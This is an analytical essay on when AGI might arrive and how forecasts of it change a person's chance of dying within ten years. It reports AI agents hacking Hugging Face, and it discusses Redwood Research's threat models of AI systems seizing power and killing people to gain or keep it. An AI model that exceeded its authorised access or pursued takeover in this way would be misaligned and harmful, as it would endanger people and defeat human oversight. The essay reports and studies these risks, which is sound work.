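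Events in late 2025 weakened this argument. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI programmer, said in October that AI agents were slop and would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". As far as Wiblin can tell, developers made no progress in those two months on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. They used more data and compute, and the models became reliable enough at each step to finish long projects.

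So an ability that seems essential may turn out not to be. But Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents, and AI gets the most practice at coding. Companies have far less data on how people manage a building site or negotiate with a supplier, and many of the relevant skills may never have been written down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks his forecast dates would be only a bit later if he modelled data shortages.

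The chance that AGI is more than ten years away depends heavily on how many discoveries are still missing. If discoveries of the right kind happen at random about once every 15 years, there is a 51% chance that AGI takes longer than ten years if it needs one, and an 86% chance if it needs two. If a larger workforce and help from AI doubled the rate of discovery, these figures would fall to 26% and 62%. Nobody knows the rate or how many discoveries AGI needs, if any, which is a good reason to assign some probability to very late dates.

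### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could help overcome all of these obstacles if it made AI research much faster. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI automates AI research, AI systems could build better ones fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. AGI could then arrive within a few years, even if it would take much longer on today's trends.

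AI is doing more of the research. Wiblin reports Anthropic's claim that its Claude models write 80% of its code. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months (cited by Cunningham and colleagues). In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

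Whether this leads to a runaway acceleration depends on how strong the feedback is. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress keeps accelerating, with no growth in staff or chips, if

return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1.

They set the first factor at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third factor is the 6.5 points from the capability index, so the second factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index therefore has to make research about 15% more productive.

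When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers little or no measurable speedup. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup. That works out to a gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is 60% of the gain per point needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. Fourfold is probably too high, and Kokotajlo's twofold estimate implies a gain of only 4.4% per point.

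But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the researchers think the effect is growing. A loop below the threshold still helps. In a model like this, a loop at 60% of the required strength multiplies the long-run effect of adding researchers and experimental compute by 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5. Progress would gradually slow, however, if those inputs stopped growing.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might stall. Suppose a training process has two parts, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's compute to zero, the whole process would become only twice as efficient. Researchers would also need chips for their experiments. And AI might improve at mathematics and code while making little progress on messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

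Opinion is divided on the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI models are improving at an accelerating rate. Marcus replies that the company has shown only faster coding under human control. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Clark later gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

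AGI could arrive before 2037 without a self-sustaining loop, because the existing trend in task lengths could be enough if it carries over to ordinary jobs. Doubt about the loop is therefore a reason to be less confident about AGI by 2028, but not necessarily by 2036.

### Limits on computing power

AI has improved while companies rapidly increased the compute they use, and that growth in compute will probably slow. Wiblin reports that the world's available AI compute is tripling every year, and that the price of a given amount of compute fell by about 30% a year over the past decade. Even if prices kept falling that fast, spending would have to grow 2.1-fold every year for compute to keep tripling. The roughly $600 billion that the AI industry is investing in 2026 would have to become almost $12 trillion in 2030, which is implausible unless AI is already earning trillions. Companies also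 need electricity and places to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect the length of tasks AI can complete. In the model, task length depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers improve algorithms through experiments, which also use compute, so in the long run efficiency grows in proportion to compute. If compute's growth rate halves, task lengths take twice as long to double.

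They tested part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The results roughly fitted their model, though the researchers don't consider them decisive. They then applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI would complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

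Those dates already look too late, because they start from the old doubling time of seven months. At the current pace, AI would progress from 16-hour tasks to one-month tasks in about 14 months. The model also assumes that experiments, not labour, limit research, which rules out a runaway research loop. Its main result, that task lengths grow in proportion to compute, may still be right.

Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027 for a different reason. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match what a model gains from using 100 times more compute to answer a question. Such increases were practical while companies used very little compute for this kind of training, but he thinks they soon won't be. Most further gains would then come from models thinking for longer, which costs money every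 time someone uses them. Epoch AI replies that there is little data on reinforcement learning, and that abilities that are expensive today soon become cheap.

A slowdown would delay AGI more if AGI were still far away when the slowdown began. At four months per doubling, task lengths would double 12 times between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, well past the seven doublings needed for year-long tasks. A slowdown in 2031 would then come after AI had already reached that point. At seven months per doubling, AI would only just reach year-long tasks by the end of 2030, and any extra progress needed for reliability or messy work would have to come during the slowdown. The expected slowdown is therefore a much better argument for a late date for someone who also thinks today's tests miss a lot of what AGI requires.

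### Deliberate delay

Governments or companies could also deliberately slow AI development. This would delay AGI past 2036 only if AI alarmed people before AGI arrived, they agreed on limits that all the leading developers obeyed, and those limits lasted for years.

Alarm about AI seems quite likely. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic warns that AI that fully builds its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. Clark reports that staff of the major Western AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories, who number over 1,350 according to Wiblin, include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

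Agreement is harder to reach. The statement asks for the means to slow AI down, and someone can sign it without wanting to use them yet. Every company and country also has a reason to keep going if it thinks its rivals will. But a government's position can change quickly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the Trump administration, which had favoured leaving AI alone, reacted with new policy after Anthropic unveiled Mythos.

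A short delay wouldn't much change the probability that AGI is more than ten years away. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a complete two-year stop would raise this probability from 60% to 66%. At 12% a year, the same stop would raise it from 28% to 36%. If one company halted training for a few weeks after an accident, the probability would hardly change. The two-year figures assume no progress during the stop, but companies might keep buying chips and researchers might keep having ideas, so progress could partly catch up afterwards.

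### Soon or much later

Some people who follow AI think AGI will probably arrive either within a few years or much later. They reason that compute and the number of researchers are growing unusually fast now. If AI becomes good enough to generate the revenue to fund further growth, or to take over much of the research, progress will continue. If it doesn't, growth in both will slow around 2030. A thousandfold increase in effective compute takes three years if it grows tenfold each year but ten years if it doubles each year, so such a slowdown would considerably lower the yearly chance of reaching AGI.

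Two invented forecasts show why this matters. In the first, AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. In the second, that chance is 10% a year from 2027 to 2030 and 2% a year afterwards.

| | Steady 5% | 10%, then 2% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2027–2030 | 19% | 34% |
| AGI arrives in 2031–2036 | 22% | 7% |
| After 2036 or never | 60% | 58% |
| After 2036 or never, if 2030 ends without AGI | 74% | 89% |
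| After 2060 or never | 17% | 36% |

The two forecasters would give about the same chance today that AGI takes longer than ten years, but the second thinks AGI by 2030 is almost twice as likely as the first does. If 2030 passed without AGI, the second would be much surer than the first that it will take longer than ten years from today. Someone who gave the two forecasts equal weight today would put the chance of that at 59% now, and at 80% at the end of 2030 if AGI had not arrived.

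The second pattern probably overstates how suddenly things would change. Companies will have built an enormous number of chips by 2030, and researchers can keep finding uses for them even if the total then grows slowly. AI that falls short of AGI might also be doing much of the research by then, which could keep the yearly chance of AGI arriving high. A fall in that chance from 10% to perhaps 4% or 5% seems easier to defend than a fall to 2%.

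### Evidence that should change the estimate

The most useful observations are ones that people who expect AGI soon and people who expect it late would predict differently.

| What to watch | Reason to expect AGI sooner | Reason to expect AGI later |
|---|---|---|
| Messy work | AI runs a real business for months with little help | AI still fails at this around 2029, though its coding scores keep rising |
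| Learning on the job | A system gets steadily better at an unfamiliar job | Nobody has built such a system by 2030 |
| AI research | Controlled trials show gains above 15% per index point | Gains level off because researchers are waiting for compute |
| Compute | The world's AI compute keeps tripling each year after 2028 | Growth slows sharply before AI can do most computer work |
| Policy | Attempts at international limits collapse | The United States and China enforce limits on training for years |

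Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is more than ten years away. They also think AI has a 60% chance of running a small business without help by the end of 2028 if AGI is coming by 2036, and a 15% chance if it isn't. If AI succeeds, their estimate of the chance that AGI is more than ten years away should fall to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.60), or 20%. If it fails, the estimate should rise to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.40), or 68%. Success would change their estimate more than failure because they thought success was less likely.

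## The chance of dying in the next ten years

People can look up their chance of dying in the next ten years in a life table, an official table of the chance of dying at each age, based on recent deaths. Life tables leave out any danger from AGI, because AGI hasn't arrived. How much a person should add for that danger depends partly on how likely they think it is that AGI is more than ten years away. For a young adult, the addition can be larger than the chance given by the table.

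### The formula

A first estimate needs three probabilities:

- q is ordinary ten-year mortality, the chance of dying within ten years from the causes that a life table covers.
- a is the chance that AGI arrives within ten years, which is 100% minus the later-than-ten-years credence.
- d is the chance that AGI, if it arrives in that time, kills the person before the ten years are over.

To be alive at the end of the ten years, a person has to survive ordinary causes, which has a probability of 1 − q, and also survive AGI, which has a probability of 1 − ad. If the two dangers are independent, these probabilities multiply, so

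chance of dying = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − ad).

The product ad is the AI term. When both q and ad are small, the answer is close to q + ad. The exact answer is slightly lower, because some people AGI would kill would have died of something else within the decade.

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) estimates that at 2024 death rates, 98,027 of every 100,000 Americans would reach 30 and 96,428 would reach 40. Dividing the second number by the first gives a 30-year-old a 98.4% chance of surviving the decade, so q is 1.6%. The table below repeats the calculation for ages 50 and 70, then adds an AI term in which d is 10%.

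| Age | Ordinary mortality, q | Total if a = 20% | Total if a = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.6% | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 7.4% | 11.2% |
| 70 | 24.4% | 26.0% | 29.0% |

If the chance of AGI within ten years is 20%, the AI term is 2%. That more than doubles a 30-year-old's risk of dying in that time but raises a 70-year-old's by only about a sixteenth.

Suppose someone lowers their estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years from 60% to 20%, which raises their estimate of the chance that it is more than ten years away from 40% to 80%. The AI term then falls from 6% to 2%. For a 30-year-old, this cuts the total risk of dying in the next ten years by more than half. For a 70-year-old, it cuts the total risk by three percentage points, which is less than half the difference in risk between American men and women of that age.

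Real forecasts differ about as much as these two examples. If d is still 10%, a 30-year-old's total risk is about 9% using Kokotajlo's 24% chance that AGI is more than ten years away, and about 3% using the Forecasting Research Institute expert panel's figure of perhaps 85%.

Ordinary mortality also varies a lot between groups. The British figures below come from *National Life Tables, United Kingdom*, published by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and based on death rates from 2021 to 2023.

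| Age | American men | American women | British men | British women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 6.8% | 4.2% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 70 | 28.4% | 20.9% | 27.6% | 19.8% |

The table gives averages for whole populations. A healthy 30-year-old who doesn't use drugs and seldom drives probably has a lower q, so AI makes up a larger share of that person's risk.

### The break-even point

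The AI term equals ordinary mortality when ad = q, or a = q/d. If the chance of AGI within ten years is higher than this, AGI is a bigger danger to the person over the decade than everything in the life table put together. For Americans, the break-even values are:

| Chance that AGI kills the person, d | Age 30 | Age 50 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | Never | Never |
| 10% | 16% | 55% | Never |
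| 25% | 7% | 22% | 98% |
| 50% | 3% | 11% | 49% |

"Never" means that even certainty of AGI within ten years would not make the AI term as large as ordinary mortality.

If d is 10%, the break-even chance of AGI within ten years is only 16% for a 30-year-old, and only 6% for a British woman of that age. Almost every forecaster who accepted that d would put her past the break-even point. For a 50-year-old, the break-even chance is 55%, and published forecasts fall on both sides of it, so the answer depends much more on whose forecast is right.

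### If AGI takes longer

If AGI arrives after 2036 or never, the AI term is zero, but AI systems that fall short of AGI, a nuclear war or a pandemic could still add to ordinary mortality. If w is the chance that one of these kills the person within ten years, the person's risk of dying in a decade without AGI is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − w).

Some people have already died in incidents involving AI systems. For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases and sorted the fatal and near-fatal incidents into five categories: robots, essential services, hazardous guidance, algorithmic recommendations and conversational agents. Life tables already include such deaths up to the year of their data, so w should include only an increase above that level. The larger worry is probably that someone will use AI to help make a pathogen, which could happen well before AGI.

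A rough estimate for nuclear war shows that w can matter as much as the AI term. One forum commenter assumed a 0.39% chance each year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and a 50% chance that it would kill a given person in Britain. Together, these give that person about a 1.9% chance of being killed in such an exchange over ten years. That would raise a 30-year-old British man's risk of dying from 1.1% to 3.0%, even if he were certain that AGI was more than ten years away. The commenter acknowledged that some other estimates are much lower.

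The threshold for AGI affects which term a death counts toward. The expert panel's definition is strict, so an AI system might be able to kill a great many people without meeting it. Someone who uses the panel's low chance of AGI within ten years should allow for a larger w. Otherwise the decade will look safer than the panel thinks it is.

### From catastrophe to death

The hardest number to find is d. Researchers usually estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe, which covers more than extinction. For example, it would include a world in which AI systems hold all the power and people live on under them, even if nobody died. Using these estimates as the chance of death therefore overstates the personal risk.

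The chance of human extinction may be much lower than the chance of either extinction or permanent disempowerment. The AI-safety leaders who answered the February 2026 survey gave a median chance of 25%, and a mean of 34%, that one or the other would happen before 2100. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

Converting an estimate like this takes three numbers:

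d = chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives × average share of people who die in it × share of those deaths that come before the ten years are over.

If everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, a person's chance of dying in an AI takeover equals the share of humanity it would kill on average. That chance is 50% both for a takeover that is certain to kill half of humanity and for one that has a 50% chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills no one.

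Ryan Greenblatt estimates that share in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He defines takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power while acting egregiously against their developers' intentions. He guesses that a takeover would kill, on average, about 50% of the people alive at the time, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

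Greenblatt sees three ways an AI takeover could kill people. The AI systems might kill many people to win or keep power. Their industry might later make the Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. They might also want people dead, which he thinks is unlikely.

He expects many people to survive because keeping them alive would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very slight preference for human survival might therefore be enough. He thinks such a preference is about 85% likely, either because the systems care a little or because someone else would reward them for keeping people alive. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight preference isn't enough, perhaps because competing AI systems can't accept any delay. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance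 that the preference exists and is enough.

A slight preference would do little to prevent deaths in the takeover itself, which he expects to kill about 25% of people on average if industry doesn't cause extinction. Combining all three causes, he puts the chance that everyone dies at 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to roughly half.

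Critics think he is too optimistic. One reader put the chance that AI systems would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%. Another argued that a takeover is unlikely to kill about half of humanity, much as fatal airliner crashes tend to kill either everyone on board or only a few. People would fight back once they saw what was happening, which would give the AI system a reason to kill the rest. This critic expected a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average. The argument against a middling death toll is fairly good, but it doesn't by itself show whether a very high or a very low toll is more likely.

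Comparing Greenblatt's 50% with a life table also requires care. He counts people as dead if AI systems have drastically altered their minds without consent, even if their bodies are still alive. He gives no period for the 50%, and his figure for extinction covers the 300 years after a takeover, so some of the deaths he counts could come long after 2036.

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, in 2026 put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, one of the highest published estimates. He said that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. His 35% already includes the chance that AI becomes capable enough in time, so multiplying it by a would count that chance twice. If a takeover kills half of all people, all within the decade, the AI term is 0.35 × 0.5, or 17.5%, which is more than ten times a 30-year-old's ordinary chance of dying in that time.

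If only the deaths in the takeover itself come that soon, Greenblatt's 25% is the better multiplier, and the AI term is about 9%. With the critic's 89%, the same estimate of takeover would give an AI term of 31%, more than three times as high.

The next table converts three sets of views into a total risk for a 30-year-old American.

| Whose views | AI term | Total risk at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | At most 1% | 2.6% |
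| AI-safety leaders | About 8% | 9.4% |
| Shlegeris, with half of people dying | 17.5% | 18.8% |

The first row uses the survey by Grace and colleagues, whose respondents gave a median chance of about 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Multiplying this by a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, from the combined AI Impacts questions, gives 1%. The second row multiplies the leaders' 25% by a 63% chance of AGI within ten years, then halves the result because not everyone would die. All the rows assume that deaths follow soon after AGI arrives, and the first two also assume that the danger doesn't depend on when it arrives. Both the original estimates and these conversions are rough, but the conversions alone can't explain the gap between the first row and the last.

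### A calculation from 2022

The best-known comparison of AI with ordinary causes of death was posted under a pseudonym in 2022 by a 23-year-old man in the UK. He wanted to show that AI risk matters to people alive today, whatever they think about future generations. He estimated that, over the next 30 years, he had a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI and a 5.3% chance of dying from other causes. By these estimates, if he died in that period, the chance that AI was the cause would be 3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3), or 41%.

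He took the chance of AGI arriving in each year from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the 7.9% chance that AGI leads to an existential catastrophe from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Dividing 3.7% by 7.9% shows that he was using about a 47% chance of AGI by 2052. His figures for other causes of death came from a British life table.

Those inputs are now mostly out of date. Forecasts of AGI have changed a lot, and one reader pointed out that Carlsmith had already more than doubled his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. The table below shows the same calculation for a British man who is 23 today, using newer AGI forecasts. The 7.9% is unchanged, so that only the dates differ.

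| Forecast and period | Chance of AGI | Death from AI | Other causes | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, to 2052 | 47% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 41% |
| Expert panel, to 2056 | 48% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 42% |
| Kokotajlo, to 2056 | At least 90% | 7.1% | 5.2% | 58% |
| Expert panel, to 2036 | 15% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 63% |
| Kokotajlo, to 2036 | 76% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 89% |

Over 30 years, the expert panel's forecast gives almost the same result as the original, though the two use different thresholds for AGI. AI's share of the risk of death is larger over ten years than over 30, even with the panel's late dates, because men in their twenties rarely die of other causes.

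AI's share of the risk can easily mislead, because it describes only the cases in which the man dies young, which are rare at 23. On the panel's forecast to 2036, AI causes 63% of his risk, but he still has a 98% chance of surviving. The writer acknowledged that the 41% looks large partly because he had counted only early deaths. AI's share falls over a long enough period, since everyone eventually dies of something.

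Readers also noticed that the writer had mistakenly treated Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of death. Carlsmith's estimate included the disempowerment of humanity. If half of all people survive such a catastrophe, the original 3.7% becomes 1.85% and AI's share drops from 41% to 26%. For the expert panel's forecast to 2036, the share drops from 63% to 46%.

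Another reader objected that the calculation ignored every other kind of disaster, and supplied the nuclear estimate given earlier. Over 30 years, that risk is slightly larger than the total risk of death in the life table. The writer was surprised, and conceded that he had relied too much on discussions of extinction. Catastrophes that kill between a tenth and half of humanity may be much more likely than extinction, and they matter almost as much for a person's own risk of death.

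His own views would have produced a much higher figure. He thought the chance of catastrophe given AGI was nearer 25%, and his median date for AGI was 2040, but he used lower published numbers because more people accepted them. With 25% and the expert panel's forecast to 2056, the AI term would be 12%, or 6% if half of people survive.

### Soft numbers beside firm ones

One critic of the 2022 calculation thought it misleading to put the two kinds of risk on one chart. Statisticians get the figures in a life table by counting people who have died, but AGI has never existed, so forecasters have no past cases to count.

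The writer replied that a life table used to look ahead is also a forecast, because it assumes that today's death rates will continue. ONS likewise warns in *National life tables* (2025) that such tables don't give a true estimate of how long a person can expect to live, because death rates will rise or fall. Its cohort tables allow for expected changes, and it projects that period life expectancy at birth will rise by about five years by 2074. Death rates can also change quickly. Arias and colleagues report that American life expectancy rose by 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024. The largest reason was a fall in deaths from accidental injuries, which include drug overdoses.

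But the uncertainty about AI is far larger than the uncertainty about ordinary death rates. If death rates among people in their thirties fell by a fifth, q for a 30-year-old would fall from 1.6% to 1.3%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, a difference of a factor of hundreds of thousands.

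A second critic wanted error bars on the 3.7% estimate. The critic argued that if it could be ten times too high or too low, AI's share of the young man's risk could be anywhere from about 6% to 87%, a range too wide to justify calling AI his most likely cause of early death. The writer answered that a probability already expresses uncertainty, and that it's unclear what a range around a probability would describe.

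For a single decision, the writer is mostly right. The AI term is proportional to d, so only the average of d's plausible values affects the chance of dying. Someone who thinks d is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should estimate the same chance of dying as someone who is sure it's 10%. But a wide range means the estimate could move a lot after a few months of reading, which is a good reason not to base an expensive and irreversible choice on it.

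Averaging a and d separately can also give the wrong answer. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two views. On the first, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years and a 20% chance of killing a given person if it does, so the AI term is 16%. On the second, the chances are 20% and 2%, so the AI term is 0.4%. The correct AI term is the average of these, 8.2%. Averaging the inputs first gives 50% and 11%, whose product is 5.5%. People who expect AGI early do tend to be more worried about it, though the correlation between date and risk among the AI-safety leaders was weak (−0.25).

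### Who makes the estimates

According to its author, the 2022 calculation's biggest weakness was that hardly anyone studies these probabilities closely unless they already take the danger seriously, so the figures it used were plausibly much too high.

Surveys have a version of the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes that researchers who find the subject silly might not return a questionnaire about it. It also describes a survey of people who had chosen to work on AI safety and governance. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%. An earlier survey of AI experts in general had found much less concern.

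Some AI researchers who don't specialise in safety are worried about the danger, though. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

Self-selection would have to be very strong to make the AI term negligible for a young person. If a 30-year-old gives 20% weight to Shlegeris's view, in which the AI term is 17.5%, and 80% to the view that AI poses no danger, her AI term is still 3.5%, about twice her ordinary mortality. It falls below a tenth of her ordinary mortality only if she gives his view less than 1% weight. At 70, even the full 17.5% is smaller than ordinary mortality, so a 70-year-old has much less reason to care whether the estimates are biased.

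### Early and late arrivals

So far d has been a single number, but it probably depends on when AGI arrives. According to the 2022 calculation, an early AGI would be substantially more dangerous, because researchers would have had less time to learn how to make it do what people want. An AGI that arrives late in the decade also has less time to kill anyone before the decade ends. If AGI arrived in November 2036, it would add almost nothing to the risk of dying by December, however dangerous it was.

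Two people can therefore face different risks even if they have the same credence that AGI is more than ten years away. The previous section's two invented forecasts (a steady 5% a year, and 10% a year until 2030 followed by 2%) give almost the same credence. Suppose d is 15% for an arrival by the end of 2030 and 5% for an arrival between 2031 and 2036. The AI term is then 3.9% for the steady forecast and 5.5% for the second, because the second gives a higher chance of arrival by the end of 2030, when d is higher.

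In May 2026 Jeff Kaufman, who is building an early-warning system for engineered pandemics, estimated about a 10% chance that he and his readers would be dead by 2028. He gave the estimate in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, a post about his family's giving, and told readers not to put much weight on the numbers. A 40-year-old American man has about a 0.7% chance of dying from ordinary causes over two years, so if Kaufman's figure were right, catastrophe would account for more than 90% of such a man's risk of death in that period.

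A reader thought this was far too high and put the chance below 1%. Kaufman's forecast gave a 10% chance of dying in a global catastrophe by mid-2028, 24% by mid-2035 and 25% by 2040. The reader wasn't sure whether the 2040 figure should be 10% or 70%, but thought that only 1% of that risk fell before mid-2028 and about 60% of it before mid-2035. If he had also chosen 25% for 2040, his estimates would have been 0.25% by mid-2028 and 15% by mid-2035. The two would then differ by a factor of 40 over the next two years and by a factor of 1.6 over the next nine. One advantage of a ten-year estimate is that it is less sensitive than shorter ones to disagreements about timing.

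### Dwelling on the numbers

Several readers of the 2022 calculation found it upsetting. One had met young people in the effective altruism movement and, for some of them, worried more about death by suicide or risky behaviour in the next decade than about death in an existential catastrophe. This reader's intuition was that a preoccupation with dying in such a catastrophe was associated with poor mental health. Another feared that people who think about their own deaths in detail become less playful and imaginative, and then make worse decisions about their work.

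The writer shared the worry about mental health and said it had been his main hesitation before posting, but he argued that 3.7% over 30 years is fairly low compared with all the risks of a lifetime. This didn't reassure one reader, who had never realised that the chance of dying from ordinary causes over the same period was about 5% and found that frightening too. Another reader, who had known about AI risk for some time, said the post had made it feel real for the first time, and some people think better about a danger once it feels real. Nobody in the discussion had data on which reaction is more common.

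Going over the numbers repeatedly has little practical use, because one person can do very little to lower d. When a reader asked Kaufman whether he would move to Australia or New Zealand to escape an engineered pandemic, he said that moving would help in only a small fraction of the bad futures, and that he likes living in Boston. Someone who finds the subject distressing can reasonably work out the figure once, or skip it. A 30-year-old American still has a 96% chance of being alive at the end of the decade, assuming a 20% chance of AGI within ten years and a 10% chance that it would kill them.

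## Whether a later AGI makes for a longer or a shorter life

Whether a later AGI lengthens a person's expected life depends on their age, on how much safer AI becomes before AGI arrives, and on how likely AGI is to bring medical gains. If AGI arrives after 2036, it can't kill anyone before then, so without those gains a later date could only help. But some people expect AGI to lead to medicine that cures most diseases and stops or reverses aging. If they are right, a later date also means that more people will die before the treatments exist.

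### A simulation from 2023

In 2023, a pseudonymous American born in 2001 published a simulation of these effects, *AKA My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*. Each run follows one life through five steps:

1. Until AGI arrives, the person faces the yearly chance of dying in the US life table for men.
2. The year of AGI comes from a curve that the author fitted by eye to a Metaculus forecast, with a median of 2034.
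3. When AGI arrives, the person either dies from it or survives. The author chose these odds, which improve the later AGI comes and level off at a 98% chance of survival.
4. If the person survives, there is an 80% chance that somebody eventually solves aging.
5. The solution takes a random time to arrive, five years on average, and the person faces ordinary death rates until then.

Over many runs, someone born in 2001 met these ends:

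| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves aging | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before aging is solved | 1% |
| Lives to see aging solved | 43% |

Of the 90% who live until AGI, 39% die from it (35 / 90). The five-year wait for treatments lowers the chance of living to see aging solved by only one percentage point, because someone born in 2001 would be in their thirties at the median date, an age when few people die. For anyone born after about 1970, the two most likely outcomes were dying from AGI and living to see aging solved. The earlier people were born, the more likely they were to die before AGI. In *All of ImmortalityOrDeathByAGI's Comments + Replies*, a commenter told the author that the 10% chance of dying before AGI was overconfident, since something might slow AI development.

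The author also ran the simulation with longer timelines. They are twice as long as Metaculus's in the summary of the results, but three times as long in the list of assumptions, with a median of 2056. Three times is probably right, because Metaculus's median of 2034 is 11 years after 2023 and 2056 is 33 years after it. With the longer timelines, most people had a 1–4% chance of dying from AGI, and the two most likely outcomes were dying before AGI arrived and living to see aging solved.

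The later date doesn't account for all of that improvement. The author had also lowered the assumed risk from AGI at any given date, to a 15% chance of killing everyone if it arrived in 2023, falling to 1% by 2060. Because both inputs changed at once, we can't tell from the two runs how much a later date helps by itself.

### 40 years against 1,400

Bostrom (2026) uses a formula to address that question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) might prevent most of these deaths.

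His simplest model offers two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

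which means when x is below about 97%.

The general condition also allows for the quality of life. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the values of a year of life before and after it, launching now is better than never launching when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The 97% limit depends mostly on the assumed 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

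Comparing "now" with "never" says little about a later AGI, because a delay leaves the benefits available to whoever is still alive. Bostrom therefore adds a launch date t and lets the risk fall by a fixed fraction each year. If the risk is p₀ today and shrinks at a continuous rate r, a person's expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first part is the expected number of years before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance of surviving it, times the long life that follows. The total is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). Until then, another year of safety work saves more expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths in that year, and after that it saves less.

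If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk reaches 18.6%. Starting from 20%, that takes eight months. Some of his other results are:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
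| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 31 years comes from his formula. His table gives 14.3 years instead, which is probably a copying error, because the table gives the same figure for a risk of 80%.

The waits are short when safety work is very slow, because waiting gains little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. They also depend on what people value. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait disappears, but adding a typical degree of risk aversion makes it 1.1 years.

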